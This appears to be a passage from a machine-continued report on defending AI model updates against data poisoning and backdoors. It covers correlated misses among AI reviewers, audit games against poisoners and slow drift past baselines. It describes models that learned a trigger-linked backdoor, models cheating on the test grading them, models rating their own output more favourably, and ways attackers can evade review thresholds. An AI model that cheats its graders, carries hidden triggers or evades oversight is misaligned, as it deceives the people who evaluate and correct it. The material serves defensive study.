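In a similar experiment on harmful behaviour, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on the test that graded it, as requested in the system prompt. Training on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When four fifths of the examples were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate was higher, at 15.7%, but it was only 4.5% under a normal system prompt.

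Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so training could link the German to either. It links it mostly to the task, which seldom comes up in conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simple model of this, the share of the behaviour that the trained model picks up is

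L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. Adding unrelated data leaves L at 3%, and in the real experiment, too, replacing the clean lists with general instructions produced no German. The formula does not explain everything, since another model learned the behaviour without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

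A company that tested the German dataset by training a trial model on it alone would have found nothing. A company's approval of a dataset therefore holds only for the mixture it tested. Ten pending updates can form 1,023 combinations, but users will get only one combination, so the company can run the full set of tests on that one. If it later adds or drops an update, even a harmless one, it should test again.

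Both studies give good evidence of the problem, at least in small models with data that researchers constructed. They give less support to testing the combined model as a remedy, because the test still has to include the trigger. Testers can try whatever distinguishes one source of data from the rest, such as a name, a template or a system prompt. An approximate guess may be enough. In the cheating experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger raised misaligned answers to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

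The company could also remove such distinguishing features before it mixes data from different sources. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every example, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. But they knew the trigger, and they have not tested deletion as a general defence. An attacker could use a trigger that the company cannot delete, such as the subject of the question.

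### Checks that miss the same things

Two checks that each miss 44% of harmful updates would together miss 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%, if their mistakes were independent. If they failed on exactly the same updates, they would still miss 44%, and the second check would add nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for everything in between. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful updates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

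m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. It found that the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 between different families. The table applies these values to the example of 1,000 updates a week, with 260 harmful updates a year.

| Correlation between misses | Share of harmful updates both checks miss | Missed in a year |
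|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 19% | 50 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 28% | 72 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 32% | 84 |
| 1 (same misses) | 44% | 114 |

Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A panel of k judges with an average correlation ρ is worth about k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

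The problem is worse when the reviewer is closely related to the model under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and a model acting as judge tended to overrate weaker models, especially related ones, because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. More accurate models also made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern.

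Models may also favour work they take to be their own. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated identical output as more correct and less harmful when researchers presented it as the model's own. This bias affected decisions to approve code changes, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. A company should therefore not have a model review its own update in the conversation that produced it. It should also avoid training the reviewer on the same new data as the updated model, since one poisoned batch could then corrupt both.

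There is only weak evidence for choosing a reviewer from another model family, though this is often suggested. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal calculations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

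Under the formula, making one check more accurate can reduce joint misses more than making the two checks less correlated. If each check misses 44%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 28% to 26%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting one check's miss rate to 30% reduces them to 21%.

Checks that use different evidence plausibly share fewer blind spots. For example, a record of which accounts supplied the ratings does not depend on whether a language model finds the answers convincing. But none of these studies measured how often two checks miss the same fault in a model update. A company can measure this for its own checks by planting known faults. If both checks missed 28 of 100 planted faults, the true rate of joint misses would probably be between 20% and 38%, just enough to show that the checks' misses are not independent. Repeating one check can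 catch faults it missed by chance, though not those it is unable to detect. Ten audits by the same AI agent found far more than a single audit did.

### Rules that an attacker can learn

An attacker who knows that reviewers see only updates with a suspicion score of 9 or more will aim for 8. Employees and contractors can often learn such a rule, and outsiders may infer it from which submissions succeed. Some reviews therefore have to be unpredictable.

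A small inspection game shows how many. Suppose an outsider offers a data contractor $10,000 in advance to slip poisoned examples into a low-tier update. If a reviewer catches this, the contractor loses a contract worth $100,000. A review costs the company $500, and catching the poison saves it $5,000. The table shows each side's gains and losses, with the company's measured against not reviewing.

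| | Company reviews | Company does not review |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor cheats** | Contractor −$90,000, company +$4,500 | Contractor +$10,000, company $0 |
| **Contractor is honest** | Contractor $0, company −$500 | Contractor $0, company $0 |

Neither side has a stable fixed choice. If the company never reviews, the contractor cheats, so the company should start reviewing. If it always reviews, the contractor stays honest, so the company gains by stopping. If the company reviews with probability y, cheating earns the contractor $10,000 − $100,000y on average, which is positive only when y is below 10%. If the contractor cheats with probability x, a review earns the company $5,000x − $500 on average, which is positive only when x is above 10%. At equilibrium, the company reviews 10% of the time and the contractor cheats 10% of the time.

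Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general result. The review rate equals the gain from cheating divided by the penalty, and the cheating rate equals the cost of a review divided by the reward for a catch. Doubling the penalty to $200,000 would therefore leave the cheating rate at 10%, because the company would halve its review rate.

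Real people depart from this prediction. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, but also reduced offences more than the theory predicts. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of populations of limited size, high penalties could eliminate cheating.

A company can do better than the equilibrium by committing to a review rate in advance. At a 12% rate, the contractor would lose $2,000 on average by cheating. *Audit Games* (2013) analyses this kind of commitment, where the defender announces a random allocation of audits and the attacker responds to it. To keep the commitment, the company has to continue paying for reviews even when they find nothing. If reviewers catch only half of the poison, it also has to review twice as often. A stranger with a free account has almost nothing to lose, so reviews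 could block such an attacker, but no review rate would deter them.

Purely random audits are too sparse to be much of a deterrent. If reviewers audit seven of 987 unreviewed updates a week and catch 90% of the harmful ones they inspect, a given harmful update has a 0.64% chance of discovery. To deter an attacker, the penalty would have to be more than 150 times the gain. An attacker who has to repeat the attack is more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of discovery over c rounds as 1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ, where auditors inspect m of n items in each round and recognise a fault with probability d. Over 100 weekly batches, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 47%.

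The company could move six of the seven audits to the 50 updates that scored just below the threshold. A harmful update in that group would then have a 10.8% chance of being discovered, enough to deter the contractor. But this would leave only one audit a week for the other 937 updates, so the company would learn much less about them, and an attacker who knew the arrangement would aim for a lower score. The chance of review should therefore decrease gradually as scores get lower, but never reach zero.

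The best evidence for unpredictable review comes from network security, where analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who knows the analysts' policy for choosing alerts and which alerts they have already examined. They repeatedly trained a partly random policy against the attacker's best response.

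In a test with recorded network attacks, the trained policy roughly halved losses compared with spreading effort evenly over all types of alert. Spreading effort evenly did much better than following the detection software's fixed priorities, which let the attacker choose attacks that analysts rarely examined. In a second test with credit card fraud, the trained policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the policy only about 5% worse in the network test. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) likewise randomises the order in which auditors examine alerts about database access.

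These results support randomness well, but the tests had only a few types of attack and alert, and the researchers could estimate how each attack behaved. A company reviewing model updates does not have those estimates. It can still require people to approve every high-tier update, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing a rule that has no exceptions.

### Checks that learn only from reviewed cases

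As in content moderation, a check trained on reviewers' decisions learns nothing from cases nobody reviewed. If it wrongly treats ratings in Swahili as safe, its next version will probably make the same mistake.

Many other fields have this problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, lending and financial auditing among them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes it in an AI system where one component decides which actions the system carries out and then learns only from those. The paper recommends testing a sample of the rejected actions, at a rate that does not depend on the component's scores.

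Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims. In their simulations, an insurer using this strategy could end up with a wrong model of fraud no matter how many claims it investigated. Insurers appeared to reach the correct model if they instead chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. They still concentrated on suspicious claims but sometimes investigated others.

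If a check gives harmful updates very low scores, though, reviewing updates in proportion to their scores will be slow to reveal the error. Reviewers would examine an update scored at 0.01% one-hundredth as often as one scored at 1%. The random audits already give every update some chance of review, and the company can use their results for training if it weights them properly. For example, if it audits seven of 987 updates, each audited update should count as 141.

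The weighted estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the weekly example, the checks clear 114 harmful updates a year, but a year of audits would usually find none or one of them, giving an estimate of 0 or 141. Random audits can prevent a check from learning a permanent mistake about a common kind of update, but they are too few for it to learn much about a rare kind.

### A baseline that moves

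Comparing each candidate with the live version can miss a slow trend, even when nobody is splitting a change on purpose. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10% of its answers, and each weekly update raises that rate by 1% of its current value. On a test with 2,000 questions, the first update would add two flattering answers, which looks like chance. After a year the number would rise from 200 to 336, but no weekly comparison would show a clear increase.

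An attacker can cause such a shift deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes detectors that learn what is normal for equipment such as water tanks and regularly retrain on new readings. An attacker who feeds in slightly false readings can teach the detector to accept a later attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that this gradual poisoning worked for small attacks, but larger ones set off an alarm, either on the false readings or on a sample of clean validation data.

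For the same reason, the company could keep a fixed reference model, an old version that it stores unchanged and compares with every candidate. In the flattery example, comparison with a year-old version would show the increase from 200 to 336, far more than chance would produce. The test questions and the model that grades the answers must also stay fixed. If the company updated the grader with the same feedback as the chatbot, the grader might also start giving flattery higher scores.

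Checks against a fixed reference can still miss some changes. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared the robots' prediction errors with a baseline from before the corruption. Below a certain rate of change, the detectors treated the corruption as normal variation, and above it they soon raised an alarm. None detected corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle. The robots were simple, so the results do not provide thresholds for a language model.

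The reference also becomes harder to use as it ages, because after a year many of its differences from the live version will be deliberate improvements, which somebody has to separate from the drift. It may also have faults, like the earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, which was also too flattering. A company could keep several references, such as the last fully reviewed version and one from each of the past few years, and replace one only after a full review. The case for this is strong for behaviour the company already measures, but researchers have not tested it on a long series of real model updates.

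### Staged release and monitoring

Some harmful updates will pass every check, so the company also needs to limit the damage they can do. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users first. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a day, and 1% of them go to the new version on the first day. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would occur about 100 times. Even a monitor that detected only half of these cases would raise about 50 alerts, and the company could stop the release before it reached all users, when the fault would occur about 10,000 times a day.

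A fault that affects one conversation in 10 million would probably not appear during that first day. A backdoor is even harder to catch, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete before using the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' model never answered in German unless the name Michael was present, so monitoring ordinary conversations would not have revealed the backdoor. A monitor can catch a backdoor only after someone uses the trigger, and only if it flags the result as harmful. The company can then search stored conversations for earlier uses of the same trigger.

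Staged release is also poor at catching harm that develops slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, because a one-week trial cannot show what happens after three months. The company can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for longer, but those users miss any improvements.

Some damage happens faster than a monitor can respond. One of Hong's simulated robots, which hops on a single leg, fell an average of 25 steps after corruption of a certain strength began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. That robot was unstable to begin with, but an assistant that sends payments could have a similar problem. If it sends 200 payments an hour and its monitor takes an hour to notice a fault, 200 payments could go out before the fault is noticed. Holding each payment for two hours would give the company time to cancel them. For actions that nobody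 can reverse, a delay or a spending limit is more dependable than a faster alarm.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores an earlier version. This stops a fault from causing further harm if the earlier version does not have it, but leaves most of the existing harm in place.

| Harm already done | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|
| Users followed bad advice | Identify and warn them |
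| The model sent payments or deleted files | Recover the money and restore backups, where possible |
| The model wrote insecure code | Find the code and have its owners repair it |
| The model revealed private data | Replace exposed passwords and inform the people affected, since nobody can recall the data |
| Its answers entered another model's training data | Remove them and retrain that model |
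| Other people downloaded the weights | Warn them, since the company cannot withdraw the copies |

The company also has to know how far back to roll the model. If a backdoor entered six months ago, a company that releases 34 versions a week has released almost 900 since then, and any of them may contain it. Returning to the last clean version would discard half a year of improvements unless the company repeats the training without the bad data. It can repeat the training only if it has kept the old weights and a record of which data went into each update.

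Training the current model on more clean data would take less work, but it may not fully remove the backdoor. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training made the backdoor seem to disappear. They conclude that such training only switches a backdoor off, because the backdoor worked when the preference data were also poisoned. However, in their one test that added more poison after clean preference training, the backdoor did not return. A company that repairs a model this way should still test it with the known trigger after every later update.

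A partial rollback can give users a combination that nobody has tested, such as last month's weights with this month's system prompt, tools and stored documents. The old model might, for example, misuse a payment tool added this month. The company should therefore store each model version with the prompt, tools and documents it used, and rehearse restoring them together before an emergency.
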